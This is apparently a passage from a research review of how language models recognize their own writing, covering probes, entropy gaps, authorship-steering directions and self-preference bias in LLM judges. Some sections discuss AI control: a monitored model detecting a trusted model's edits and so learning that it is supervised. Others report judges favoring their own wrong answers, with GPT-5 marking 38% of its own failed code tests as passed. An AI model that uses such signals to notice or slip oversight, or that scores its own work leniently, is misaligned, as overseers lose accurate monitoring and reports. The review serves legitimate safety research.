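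The habit also makes stronger models look better at recognition than they are. Accuracy on pairs correlated with a model's Arena rating at 0.58 to 0.80, depending on the task. When St. Amand and colleagues kept only rivals within 20 rating points, the correlations fell to between 0.03 and 0.27. This smaller set contained few comparisons, many of them between models from the same developer. Still, a new model at the top of the leaderboard could do well on pairs merely because its answers are better than those of nearly all other models.

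Some models' answers also contain obvious clues. In Davidson and colleagues' test with answers of at most 100 words, Claude 3 Opus picked out its own answer 82% of the time when the answer began with a preamble, 75% when it included a refusal and 62% when it had neither. For Llama 3 70B, which tended to compliment the user, the figures were 80%, 88% and 67%. Both models did better than guessing even without these clues. Length can be another clue. According to St. Amand and colleagues, Ackerman and Panickssery found that a small Llama model recognized its own text less well when the texts were similar in length.

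### Ten models, one text at a time

Bai and colleagues used the harder formats. Ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4, wrote about 20 topics such as remote work and renewable energy. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words, for a total of 1,000 texts at each length. In the basic yes-or-no question, the researchers gave the model no hint that one text in ten was its own.

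Mean accuracy was 82.1% on the short texts and 72.3% on the long ones, compared with 90% for always answering "no". Bai and colleagues find the drop counterintuitive, since a longer text offers more evidence of style. Much of the drop may come from a single model. The lowest accuracy on the long texts was 11.4%. Only a model that claimed to have written nearly every text could score that low, and only Gemini mostly answered "yes". No model scored below 47.9% on the short texts, so Gemini's accuracy must have fallen by at least 36 points, and perhaps by as much as 79. The combined fall for all ten models was 98 points. The change in Gemini's answers therefore accounts for roughly a third to four fifths of the drop, and it is little evidence about whether long texts are harder to recognize.

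Caution seems to explain some of the "no" answers. In one reasoning trace, GPT-5 leaned towards "no" because "claiming authorship without certainty isn't a good idea". Bai and colleagues also suggest that developers may have deliberately trained commercial models not to recognize themselves, to keep them from seeming conscious.

In a separate task, the models chose the author from a list of all ten names. They were right 10.9% of the time at one text length and 10.3% at the other, close to the 10% expected from random guessing. The paper is inconsistent about which figure belongs to which length. GPT and Claude models had written 40% of the texts but received 94.0% of the guesses on short texts and 97.7% on long ones. In their reasoning traces, the models often described these families as the most advanced and credited them with the best writing. This looks like a variant of the models' habit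 of claiming the better text as their own, except that here they credit it to a famous model family.

The list result is stronger evidence of failure than the yes-or-no result. The models put 97.7% of their guesses on GPT and Claude, but they could still have been right about 42% of the time if they had matched those guesses to the right texts. However, the task mostly tests whether a model can name other models, and a model might recognize its own style without being able to name itself. GPT-5 sometimes dismissed "gpt-5" as fake on the grounds that no such model existed yet. When asked who it was, GLM-4.5 called itself Claude in five of ten trials, although the other nine models always gave the right family. The word "you" may also be ambiguous, because a model can write in one persona and answer in another. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* studies this problem.

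### What a score below 90% can hide

Bai and colleagues conclude that the models lack self-recognition, and that it is therefore not the main reason judges favor their own text. The accuracy figures alone cannot support this. Let h be the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate. When one text in ten is the model's own,

accuracy = 0.1h + 0.9(1 − f) = 0.9 + 0.1h − 0.9f.

A model beats the 90% baseline only if its hit rate is more than nine times its false-alarm rate.

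For example, if a model is shown 1,000 texts, 100 of them its own, and answers "yes" to 30% of its own and 5% of the others, its accuracy is only 88.5%, below the 90% it would get by always answering "no". But 30 of its 75 "yes" answers are correct, so a "yes" raises the chance that the text is its own from 10% to 40%. In an even mix of texts, its accuracy would be 62.5%.

F1 is more informative, and it somewhat supports Bai and colleagues. The model in the example has an F1 of 0.34, while all ten of theirs scored below 0.30. But a model with 20% hits and 5% false alarms would have an F1 of only 0.24, and it too would have some information about which texts were its own. Settling the question would require both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate for each model. Without both rates, DeepSeek, Qwen, GPT-5 and Grok are hard to classify. Bai and colleagues report that these models claimed very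 few texts but had high precision, meaning that most of the texts they claimed were their own. So few correct claims are equally weak evidence for and against recognition.

The results show that these models seldom gave a useful answer when asked directly. This doesn't rule out self-recognition, which can also be implicit. For example, Asvin G. and Lindsey found that each of five chat models had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's.

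### Political analyses and labeled examples

A model did much better in *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?*, where it had only four names to choose from. The author, Juergen Dietrich, had Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Large analyze 55 political statements, such as the claim that a four-day week would raise productivity. Claude then had to say which of the four model families had written each analysis. Without examples, it was right for 70.4% of 900 texts, compared with 25% for guessing. After seeing ten labeled examples from each family, it was right for 99.6%. A small trained classifier reached an F1 of 0.991 on statements that were not in its training data, and 0.978 on another 24 new statements.

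Without being shown examples, Claude identified 79.1% of its own analyses, which Dietrich takes as tentative evidence of self-recognition. But it identified 96.9% of Gemini's, compared with 62.2% of GPT's and 43.6% of Mistral's. If Claude had privileged knowledge of its own writing, its own analyses would probably be the easiest for it to identify. A simpler explanation is that some families' analyses were more distinctive than others. Gemini's may even have stated their origin, since Dietrich had noticed in earlier work that Gemini models sometimes mention that Google trained them, and the anonymization covered the prompts but left the wording of the analyses unchanged.

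Dietrich also tested Llama 3.3 70B, which had written none of the four families' texts. It scored about 24% without examples, on a smaller sample of roughly 200 texts. Its average F1 was only 0.39 when it was given the same 40 examples that made Claude nearly perfect. Dietrich suggests that Claude's lead partly reflects self-recognition, but Claude is also a far more capable model. A better control would be a model as capable as Claude that had written none of the texts.

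Even Claude would have just missed the 90% baseline that Bai and colleagues used. It correctly claimed 79.1% of its own analyses, and Dietrich's reported scores imply that it wrongly claimed about 9.3% of the other families' analyses. If one text in ten were its own, those rates would give an accuracy of about 89.5%.

The task was very narrow, and the near-perfect scores probably would not carry over to ordinary text. Every model received the same instructions and wrote the same kind of analysis, at a setting that kept random variation low. Models repeat themselves under those conditions. GPT-5.2, for example, repeatedly used the phrase "not verifiable as stated", and forty examples are enough to reveal habits like that. The small classifier also learned the four families from labels Claude had assigned, not from a record of which model wrote each text. This can't have done much harm, since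 99.6% of the labels were correct, but it means the classifier learned in part to reproduce Claude's judgments.

A model given labeled examples can match a new text to them as a trained classifier would, without any knowledge of itself. The self-recognition task in *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a broad test of models' self-knowledge, illustrates the difference. The task is adapted from a 2024 benchmark by Laine and colleagues, on which some models scored clearly above chance, according to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). The model first continues a short passage that a person wrote. It is later given its own continuation and the person's, labeled "entity 1" and "entity 2". In half of the task, it must identify which entity it is. In the other half, it is given a new pair of texts and must match each one to the right entity, which it could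 do without recognizing either entity as itself.

A model that guesses scores 50% on each half. Li and colleagues tested 18 models from 2024 and 2025, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only one to score above 50 on every ability in the benchmark, so it did better than guessing on this task. Three people made no mistakes on the task in a pilot. But a score that combines the two halves does not measure self-recognition alone. Even the identity half can be solved by a model that doesn't recognize its own writing, if it knows it is an AI and picks the continuation that sounds less human.

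### Finding another model's edits

In *Detecting Foreign Content in Self-Generated Text*, Zhu, Bassman and colleagues had six models write stories, let a model change part of each one, and asked the original writer which part had changed. The unchanged text gave the writer a large sample of its own style for comparison. Across 36,000 stories, the writers did consistently better than guessing. Accuracy varied a good deal between pairs of models, and one model could be good at finding another's edits without the reverse being true. The writers did worse on longer stories, and changes near the beginning or end were the hardest to find.

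Here too, a model could succeed without recognizing its own writing, because an inserted sentence may clash with the surrounding text in tone or detail. A model that hadn't written the stories might notice the clash just as easily. One could test this by giving such a model the same stories and comparing its results with the original writer's.

The result matters for safety whichever explanation is right. In trusted editing, a weaker but more trusted model rewrites suspicious output from a stronger one. The stronger model may later read the edited version as part of its own earlier work. If it can detect the changes, they show that it is under supervision. St. Amand and colleagues warn that the difference in quality alone could reveal such edits.

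### Where explicit recognition is likely

A model can recognize its own text most easily when it judges two answers to the same prompt, particularly if the answers keep their original openings and the other answer comes from a weaker model. It may still claim the better answer as its own for the wrong reason. A monitor that reads one action at a time has a harder task, and it usually has no information about how many of the actions come from a copy of itself. The task becomes easier if the prompt names the model being monitored, or if the context already contains work identified as the monitor's own, which can serve as labeled examples.

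Training can also teach models to recognize their own texts. St. Amand and colleagues trained three fairly small models to claim their own texts, using at most a few hundred examples for each. They trained a Qwen model on three of the formats and tested it on the fourth, in which the user's message contained a pair of texts. Its accuracy rose by an average of 56 percentage points. The model must have started below 50% to gain that much, so it could probably already tell the texts apart but was claiming the wrong one. A small open model from OpenAI gained only 2 points in the same test. The researchers suggest that post-training on related tasks might accidentally teach models this skill.

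The evidence is also somewhat dated. St. Amand and colleagues published in August 2026 but tested models from 2025 and earlier, and Dietrich used the versions available in April 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did far better on the political analyses than the 2025 models did on a list of ten names, but the two tasks differ too much to show a trend. Desai and colleagues included newer models in their stylometric comparison, and their paper's title claims that frontier models need only one text to identify its author. The failures of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025 are therefore a poor guide to whether a current model would recognize its own writing.

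## Signals of self-recognition inside the model

A model may process its own text differently from other text even if it seldom gives a useful answer when asked who wrote it, as was true of most of the models that Bai and colleagues tested. Researchers have looked for such a difference in a model's output probabilities and in its activations, the numbers that each layer computes for each token. In open models, they can also change the activations and see whether the answer changes, which tests whether the model uses a signal or merely contains it.

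Models can contain a signal that their answers don't reflect. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) gave six open models German texts written by people and by AI. A probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, separated the two kinds of text well, and so did plain word counts. But when Laubrock asked the models whether a person or an AI had written each text, their answers were often near chance, and sometimes a model leaned further towards "AI" for the human texts than for the AI texts. In a pilot study that included messages written by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, neither model called more than 14% of its own messages AI-written.

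In *LLM Self-Recognition*, Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) trained a similar classifier on the activations of four small open models as each read its own news summaries and summaries by journalists. It separated the two with an AUROC of at least 0.98, even when the model saw the summary without the article. Perplexity worked almost as well when the model also saw the article, but without the article its AUROC fell to between 0.32 and 0.52 (guessing gives 0.5). These classifiers only had to tell a model's text from a person's, so they may have detected AI writing in general. Testing for self-recognition requires comparing a model's text with text by other models.

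### Lower entropy on a model's own text

Asvin G. and Lindsey made that comparison using entropy (H = −Σ p ln p), which measures the model's uncertainty about the next token. They report that entropy is 3 to 4 times lower on a model's own text than on other text. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model has read half of an answer. If it wrote the answer, it might give one continuation a probability of 90% and two others 5% each, for an entropy of 0.39 nats. If another model wrote the answer, the first model might give four continuations probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, for an entropy of 1.28 nats, about 3 times as high.

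In a test of five models from different developers, every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. The researchers had the models answer the same 20 questions, such as "How do vaccines work?", and measured each model's entropy as it read all five sets of answers. If one model had written more predictable prose than the others, all five would have had their lowest entropy on that model's answers. Some other comparisons make the effect look larger than it is. The median entropy of Llama 3.1 70B was 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 nats on web pages, but chat replies differ from web pages in much more than authorship.

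The gap depended on where the text appeared. For Llama, it was largest when the answers were in the assistant's turn, but it remained when they were in the user's turn, where a judge would normally see them. The gap also grew with model size, from essentially zero at about 2 billion parameters to between 0.1 and 0.4 nats at about 70 billion. The paper's abstract reports the 3-to-4-fold reduction across size classes, which is hard to reconcile with the absence of a gap in the smallest models.

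The gap appears during post-training. The researchers followed one 32-billion-parameter model, OLMo 3, through its published training stages:

| Stage | Entropy on its own text, compared with other models' text |
|---|---|
| After pretraining | Essentially no difference |
| After imitating example answers | Lower in the assistant's part of the conversation, higher elsewhere |
| After learning from pairs of better and worse answers | Lower everywhere |
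| After reinforcement learning on answers a program can check | Lower everywhere, by a wider margin |

The effect's early appearance is surprising because in the two middle stages the model learns from a fixed set of answers rather than from text it has just written. So a model doesn't need to train on its own output to acquire the effect. Asvin G. and Lindsey suggest that training only on the assistant's replies may be enough, since it makes the model more confident when it reads such replies.

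Laubrock found that post-training made the models' answers about human and AI text worse on average. As Laubrock points out, recognizing one's own text and recognizing AI text are different tasks, and post-training may improve one while distorting the other.

### How unsurprising text lowers entropy

Low entropy on a model's own text may reflect only familiarity. Asvin G. and Lindsey traced part of the effect to surprise. They fixed the start of a text, added one token that the model considered more or less likely, and measured how the model's entropy changed. The result was roughly a straight line:

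ΔH / H ≈ a × (S − H) / H + β.

Here H is the entropy before the new token, S is the token's surprise and ΔH is the change in entropy. Tokens that the model samples from its own predictions have an average surprise of H. Suppose H is 1 nat, S is 0.5 nats and a is 0.4 (an invented value). If β is zero, entropy falls by 20%, to 0.8 nats. If β is −0.2, it falls to 0.6 nats.

The value of a was similar in all the conditions tested. β was near zero for the base model and for web text, but strongly negative when the chat-trained model was about to answer in the chat format. In that format, entropy falls even when a token is exactly as surprising as expected, and falls further when the token is less surprising. A long run of such tokens can leave the model very confident.

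Surprise also seems to be a cause of the change in entropy. The researchers steered the model by adding chosen patterns to its activations while it ran. Patterns typical of surprising tokens raised its output entropy, and patterns typical of unsurprising ones lowered it. Steering with patterns that track entropy itself had almost no effect, even though a probe could easily read them.

These results are all compatible with the familiarity account, which holds that a model becomes confident after any text it finds easy to predict, usually including its own. One control suggests that familiarity is not the full explanation. The researchers kept the chat format fixed and replaced the assistant's replies with those of a Qwen model. Inside the reading model, the patterns for entropy and surprise then pointed in directions nearly unrelated to those for its own text. A model that tracked only familiarity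 would not need separate patterns for its own text and another model's. However, the Qwen model had only 3 billion parameters, so its replies may have differed in quality as well as authorship.

### Comparing an answer with a stored plan

A model might also recognize its output by remembering what it was going to write. When Asvin G. and Lindsey asked Llama 3.1 70B to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, the model tended to choose the same food each time, whereas its base version chose many different foods. When they then inserted "Haggis is" at the start of the reply, the model's entropy over the rest of the reply was higher than when the same words followed a request to describe haggis, presumably because the inserted words conflicted with a choice the model had already made.

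The model could also report the insertion. The researchers told it that someone might have written the start of its reply, and asked for a verdict after it had answered. As a model reads, it stores a record of each token, which it uses when processing later tokens. The researchers replaced the record of the general question with the record of the specific one, so that the stored plan matched the inserted text. This lowered the probability of the verdict "prefilled" from between 0.56 and 0.99 across five topics to below 0.01 in four of them and 0.16 in the other. The researchers also made the same replacement when nobody had inserted anything and the model had chosen its own topic. The stored plan then no longer matched the reply, and the model wrongly reported an insertion in all eight topics tested.

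The change worked even when the researchers made it after the reply was complete, so the model evidently compares the plan with the text only when it gives a verdict. This comparison does not use the surprise signal. Applying only the part of the change along the entropy and surprise patterns did not alter the verdict, while applying the rest reproduced the full effect. A model can therefore have low entropy on a text and still deny having written it, because the two responses come from different mechanisms.

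Claude Opus 4.1 showed similar behavior in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. When the experimenter wrote the out-of-place word "bread" as the model's reply, the model said in its next turn that the word was an accident. But when the experimenter also added the pattern for "bread" to the model's activations from before the reply, it accepted the word as intended. The study describes such abilities as highly unreliable.

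The stored plan is probably of limited use to a monitor. It exists in the activations of one conversation, so a second copy of the model that reads the finished text does not receive it. The copy could form its own plan from the same request and check whether the text matches. A match would show that the text is the answer the copy would have given, but another author who made the same choice could also have written it.

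### A direction for claiming authorship

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, looked for the mechanism behind a small model's explicit answers about which text it wrote. They tested Llama 3 8B on four collections: summaries of CNN articles, summaries of BBC articles, answers based on Wikipedia articles, and continuations of existing texts. When the model saw its own text beside a person's, it chose its own more often than chance in all four, even after the researchers trimmed the texts to the same length. But when the other text came from another chat model, trimming removed or badly damaged Llama's ability to choose correctly.

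The researchers also showed the model one text at a time and recorded the probability that it would answer "yes, I wrote this". They counted a comparison as correct if that probability was higher for the model's own text than for the person's. Therefore, a general reluctance to say "yes" could not lower the score, and guessing would give 50%.

| Texts | Chat model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| CNN summaries | 57.2% | 50.0% |
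| BBC summaries | 61.0% | 50.3% |
| Answers based on Wikipedia | 52.3% | 49.5% |
| Continuations | 65.8% | 48.5% |

The chat model did clearly better than guessing on every collection except the Wikipedia answers. The base model did no better than guessing on any of them, which again suggests that the ability comes from post-training. Removing the article and the instructions lowered the chat model's score on the one-sentence BBC summaries to 40.6%, below chance, but barely changed its score on the longer continuations.

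Perplexity would have been an excellent clue for some of these tasks. In the continuations, the model's own text had lower perplexity than the human text in 99% of pairs. Yet the model's choices were almost unrelated to perplexity, with a correlation of −0.04 for that comparison and at most 0.16 for any other. This is strong evidence that familiarity does not explain explicit claims, at least in this model. Perplexity could still affect the scores a judge gives.

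The researchers then took 290 pairs in which the model had judged both texts correctly, and averaged the difference between its activations for its own text and for the human text. This gave them a direction, a pattern they could add to the model's activations, subtract or remove. Adding it in the middle layers at a suitable strength made the model claim to have written every text, and subtracting it made the model deny writing any of them. Removing it reduced the model's claims of authorship from about 50% of texts to under 30%. Adding the direction did not make the model say "yes" to an unrelated question, so it seems to represent authorship more than agreement.

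In a further test, the researchers applied the direction only to the tokens of the text being judged, not where the model forms its answer. The model's answer about which of two texts it had written still changed. This makes it less likely that the direction acts only by forcing a particular answer.

The direction appears to measure a friendly tone. The texts that activate it most strongly are cheerful, supportive and conversational, while those at the opposite end are rude, unpleasant or technical. Developers train most assistants to sound friendly, so a model that relied on this tone would struggle to tell its own text from another assistant's, as Llama did once the texts were matched for length. But the direction was only weakly active in ordinary use, and its activation on a text had a correlation of at most about 0.15 with the probability that the model claimed the text as its own. The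 direction may therefore give experimenters strong control over whether the model claims a text without being the main signal the model normally uses.

### Personas and the likelihood ratio

In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, Asvin G. explores the idea that a model recognizes a character more than it recognizes itself. The experiment measured how likely Llama 3.1 70B was to claim one-sentence news summaries as its own. The probability was 0.85 to 0.88 for summaries it had written. It was similarly high for summaries by the model's base version and for another set that the model had not written in that setting but apparently treated as something it could have written. It was near zero for human text and for memorized famous texts, despite their very low entropy.

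Asvin G. then told the model to write summaries as each of 22 characters, such as a librarian, a pirate or a dragon. The ordinary assistant claimed the librarian's summaries as its own with a probability of 0.89 and the pirate's with a probability of 0.05, although the same weights had produced both. It was generally less likely to claim a character's text the higher its entropy on that text was relative to the character's own (correlation −0.81). The characters' judgments of one another were asymmetric. For example, the pirate claimed the dragon's summaries with a probability of 0.97, but the dragon claimed the pirate's with a probability of only 0.30.

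Asvin G. suggests that the characters use something like a likelihood ratio. A reader who wants to know whether a text is their own should ask how probable the text would be if they had written it, and how probable it would be if the likeliest alternative author had. Bayes' rule gives

odds that I wrote it = prior odds × P(text | I wrote it) / P(text | the other author wrote it).

Suppose that a model playing a pirate knows that one text in ten is its own, and that the ordinary assistant wrote the rest. It reads two texts of three tokens each, with these invented probabilities:

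| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Whole text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New summary, if the pirate wrote it | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| New summary, if the assistant wrote it | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Famous line, as the pirate | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.73 |
| Famous line, as the assistant | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.73 |

The summary is ten times as probable if the pirate wrote it, so the prior odds of 1:9 become 10:9, and the probability that the pirate wrote it rises from 10% to 53%. The famous line is much easier to predict, with an average surprise of 0.11 nats per token instead of 0.77. But both characters predict it equally well, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 10%. The test for self-recognition is now whether the model predicts a text better than the alternative author would, so familiarity alone no longer counts as evidence.

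The example does not explain why the real model gave famous texts a probability near zero instead of leaving it at the starting value. The model may have recognized the actual authors, since Asvin G. found that Llama could name famous writers from a few snippets.

The evidence for the likelihood-ratio account is correlational. For the most distinctive characters, claims of authorship went up when the character had lower entropy on a text than the assistant did. Asvin G. tried 23 alternatives as the "other author", and the assistant was among the best three for seven of the eight most distinctive characters. But when the judge was the ordinary assistant, no alternative worked as the other author, and the base model was a poor candidate. The account therefore works best for distinctive characters, such as pirates and dragons, and does not yet explain the claims of the default assistant, which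 would usually be the judge.

A steering experiment suggests that the wording of the question matters as well as the text. Steering the model along an entropy-related pattern only on the instructions before the summary raised its claims to have written human summaries from 0.16 to as much as 0.71. Steering it on the summary itself never made it claim one.

### A role marker is not a style

A chat model receives a conversation with markers showing which messages came from the user and which from the assistant. These markers could produce a kind of self-recognition that does not depend on how the text is written. Li, Li and colleagues tested this with 25 open models from 14 developers in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (October 2026). They put the same neutral text in an assistant message, a user message or a system message, which normally carries the developer's instructions.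 The tested model need not have written the text.

In 13 of the 25 models, the activations distinguished the version of the message in the assistant role from the other two versions. Seven of those 13 could also identify the message as their own, and none of the other 12 models could. Qwen3.8 27B, for example, gave the answer "you" a probability of 0.77 when the text was in the assistant role and at most 0.07 otherwise.

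The researchers then edited the mark in six models. Giving an assistant message the values of a user message reduced the rate of "you" answers to 7% or less. The opposite edit made the models answer "you" for user messages, though the effect was much stronger in some models than in others. The edits barely changed the models' answers to questions about the message's content. They also changed how some models played a guessing game in which the right move depended on who had written a message, even though nobody asked the models who had written it.

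Since the words were identical in every condition, the mark cannot be a response to style. It reflects how a message's source is labeled in the conversation, and that label can be wrong. This is relevant to self-attribution bias, which Li and colleagues did not test. Khullar and colleagues studied that bias by moving the same action between the user's part of the conversation and the model's. Rewriting the action would not remove the role marker, but moving it unchanged into the user's message would.

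### What happens if the words change

The accounts predict different results when another model rewords an answer without changing its meaning and the original model then judges it in a new conversation.

| Account | What the judge responds to | Expected effect of rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | How easily it can predict the words | Weaker if the new words are harder for it to predict, stronger if they are easier |
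| Style | Habits of wording, length and layout | Weaker to the extent that the rewrite removes those habits |
| Persona | Resemblance to the character it is playing | Little change if the text still sounds like that character |
| Stored intention | A match between the content and its plan | Little change, as long as it can form the same plan again |

Familiarity best explains much of the entropy gap but doesn't explain explicit claims of authorship well. The persona account fits those claims better, because it explains why a model claims some text it didn't write and denies writing text it produced in a pirate persona. It doesn't easily explain the five-model comparison, in which all the answers came from ordinary assistants and each model still had its lowest entropy on its own. Some finer difference in style or predictability must separate those answers. Stored intention has the clearest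 causal evidence, but only for a model that looks back at its own reply within one conversation.

These mechanisms could operate together, and a rewrite might block one but not another. The choice of rewriter would also matter, because if the judge relies on familiarity, having a copy of it reword every answer could make even another model's text look familiar. If the judge instead responds to the content it would have included, rewording won't help much.

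None of the experiments described here has tested these predictions on ordinary text. Ardoin and colleagues found that their detector remained fairly accurate after a program paraphrased the text, but they had planted an artificial signal in that text by steering the model as it wrote. Their result is therefore weak evidence about whether a model's natural habits survive rewording. A direct test would reword each model's answers with several rewriters, then measure entropy and explicit claims separately.

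Most of the evidence also comes from simple prompts and older open models, such as Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, which date from 2024. The main entropy comparison used 20 short general-knowledge questions. Li and colleagues tested much newer models, but only for role markers. Asvin G. and Lindsey did not study agents, whose contexts mix their own text with files, search results and tool output. They say they do not know how the entropy effect behaves when a model's own text and other text alternate so closely. A monitor that reads a coding agent's transcript has to handle this mixture.

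## Experiments on judges that score their own answers

A judge that recognizes its own text may still score it fairly. To test whether recognition changes verdicts, researchers have trained judges to recognize their own text better, and have told judges, truthfully or falsely, which answers were theirs. Most of this work builds on an experiment published by Panickssery and colleagues in 2024.

### Training judges to recognize their own summaries

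The researchers had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarize 1,000 news articles from each of two datasets, CNN/DailyMail and XSUM. They then showed each model its own summary of an article beside one by another model or a person. In separate conversations, they asked it which summary it had written and which it preferred. Its score on each question is the average probability it gave to its own summary, so 0.5 means it favored neither.

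GPT-4 picked out its own summaries 73.5% of the time and had a self-preference score of 0.71 on XSUM and 0.91 on CNN. Llama 2 could hardly recognize its own summaries and scored 0.51 on both datasets. Some of the preference was undeserved, because when two of the models compared the same pairs of summaries, one written by each, their self-preference scores added up to more than 1. On at least some articles, then, both models preferred their own summary.

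The researchers then used 500 of the articles to train GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to say which summary was theirs. They report that both models passed 90% accuracy. Preference rose along with recognition, even on the dataset the model had not trained on. The table shows this for GPT-3.5 and includes versions that the researchers trained on unrelated comparisons.

| Training of GPT-3.5 | XSUM, recognition | XSUM, preference | CNN, recognition | CNN, preference |
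|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Recognition, 10 examples from XSUM | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Recognition, 500 examples from XSUM | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Recognition, 500 examples from CNN | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Finding the longer summary, CNN | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Finding the summary with more vowels, CNN | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Finding the more readable summary, CNN | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.63 |

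Llama 2's results were less regular. After the full training, none of its recognition scores exceeded 0.80, but these scores measure average confidence and can be lower than accuracy.

### Why the straight line is weak evidence

The recognition and preference scores lie close to a straight line when plotted against each other. Panickssery and colleagues took this as support for the idea that recognition causes self-preference, but said it was not proof. They also ruled out the alternative explanation that training had simply made the models write better summaries, because judges slightly preferred the summaries of the untrained versions.

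The versions that learned to compare length, vowels or readability fell on the same line. The researchers saw this as a sign that their training procedure had not created the link, but to me it seems to weaken their case.

 

A version trained to find the longer CNN summary scored 0.17 for recognition and 0.19 for preference, and a version trained to count vowels, which mostly measures length, scored nearly the same on both. The simplest explanation is that these versions kept choosing the longer summary whichever question they were asked. All the prompts had similar wording and asked for a "1" or a "2", so training on one comparison may have taught the model to make that comparison every time. A version trained on authorship could likewise have answered the authorship question when asked for its preference. The line would then show only that training had taught the model to treat the two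 questions as the same.

Before fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 already tended to prefer the XSUM summaries that it recognized as its own, with a rank correlation of 0.41. But Davidson et al. and St. Amand et al. found that models tend to claim to have written whichever text they rate higher, which would produce the same correlation.

An experiment with swapped labels avoids the problem of training. The researchers labeled each summary with its source, sometimes correctly and sometimes with the two names swapped. On XSUM, GPT-4's preference for its own summaries was 0.73 with correct labels and 0.32 with swapped ones, so it mostly followed the label. The swap lowered GPT-4's score only from 0.94 to 0.89 on CNN, and made no clear difference to Llama 2 on either dataset. The labels also carry the models' reputations, so GPT-4 may have favored the name "GPT-4" because that model is known for good work,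 as a person might.

### Better answers and repeated mistakes

A strong model often prefers its own answer because the answer is better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this with math problems, factual questions and coding tasks, all of which have answers that a program can check. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of the same seven models. The judges that solved more problems also preferred their own answers more often, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.82. On math problems that only Qwen2.5 72B or the model it was compared with had solved, Qwen was right 96.6% of the time when it preferred its own answer.

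Yet when its own answer was the wrong one, it still chose that answer 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because the model was seldom wrong. Suppose a judge makes 1,000 comparisons. Its own answer is right in 960 of them, and it picks that answer in 940. In the other 40 its answer is wrong, and it picks it in 34. The judge is then correct in 940 of the 974 cases where it picks its own answer, or 96.5%, but it misses 34 of its 40 errors, or 85%. Such a judge would rank models fairly well but would rarely catch its own mistakes.

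A model could produce these results without recognizing its own answers. If it misreads a problem while solving it, it will probably misread it again while grading, and will then favor any answer that contains the same mistake. It may also be guessing when it grades, since it has already failed at the problem once.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, make this the center of their critique of earlier measurements. They compare the judge's vote for its own wrong answer with its vote for another model's wrong answer to the same question:

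excess = P(votes for its own wrong answer) − P(votes for another model's wrong answer),

where the opposing answer is the same in both cases. For example, Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers to reading-comprehension questions a 35.3% chance of winning. The excess was only 6.5 points, so it must have given other models' wrong answers about 29%.

The researchers repeated four earlier experiments in this way, including those of Panickssery and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and Mahbub and Feng. On average, 89.6% of the measured self-preference also appeared when the wrong answer was not the judge's own. About half of the results were no longer statistically significant.

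The average hides large differences between judges. These are some of the results on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests for which three other models decided which answer was worse:

| Judge | Vote for its own worse answer | Excess over other models' worse answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 22.3% | 11.9 points |
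| Gemma 2 9B | 43.5% | 22.9 points |

The larger Qwen models voted for their worse answers less often, but a larger share of those votes was specific to their own answers. Applying the 89.6% figure to much stronger judges would therefore be risky.

The excess is also an imperfect measure of recognition. It includes the judge's agreement with its own mistake when the other model made a different one. The subtraction may also remove a real preference for familiar text if the other model learned from similar data.

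### A ratio of 20 on code tests

In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) studied judges that check one criterion at a time, such as whether an answer contains no commas. Twelve models both wrote the outputs and judged them. In the coding part, which used 177 problems from LiveCodeBench, each criterion was a test that the program should pass. The researchers could run the tests, so they knew the correct verdict for every criterion.

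Their measure of bias is a ratio. Let O(J, G) be the share of the criteria failed by model G that judge J wrongly marks as met. Then

ratio(J) = O(J, J) / average of O(J, G) over models G from other families.

A ratio of 1 means the judge is as lenient with its own failures as with those of unrelated models. GPT-5's programs failed 337 tests, and GPT-5 marked 128 of these (38.0%) as passed. On average, it marked 1.88% of unrelated models' failures as passed. The ratio of the unrounded rates is 20.15.

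| Judge | Own failures marked as passed | Unrelated models' failures marked as passed | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15 | 36 points |
| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 5.97 | 17 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.0% | 22.3% | 1.71 | 16 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.34 | 20 points |

GPT-5 and Claude Haiku missed the same share of their own failures, yet GPT-5's ratio is about twelve times as high because it wrongly passed only 2% of failures by unrelated models. At 4%, its ratio would have fallen to about 10, while the difference between the two rates would have shrunk by only two points. The small denominator makes GPT-5's bias look more extreme but does not create it, since GPT-5 also had the largest difference of the twelve judges.

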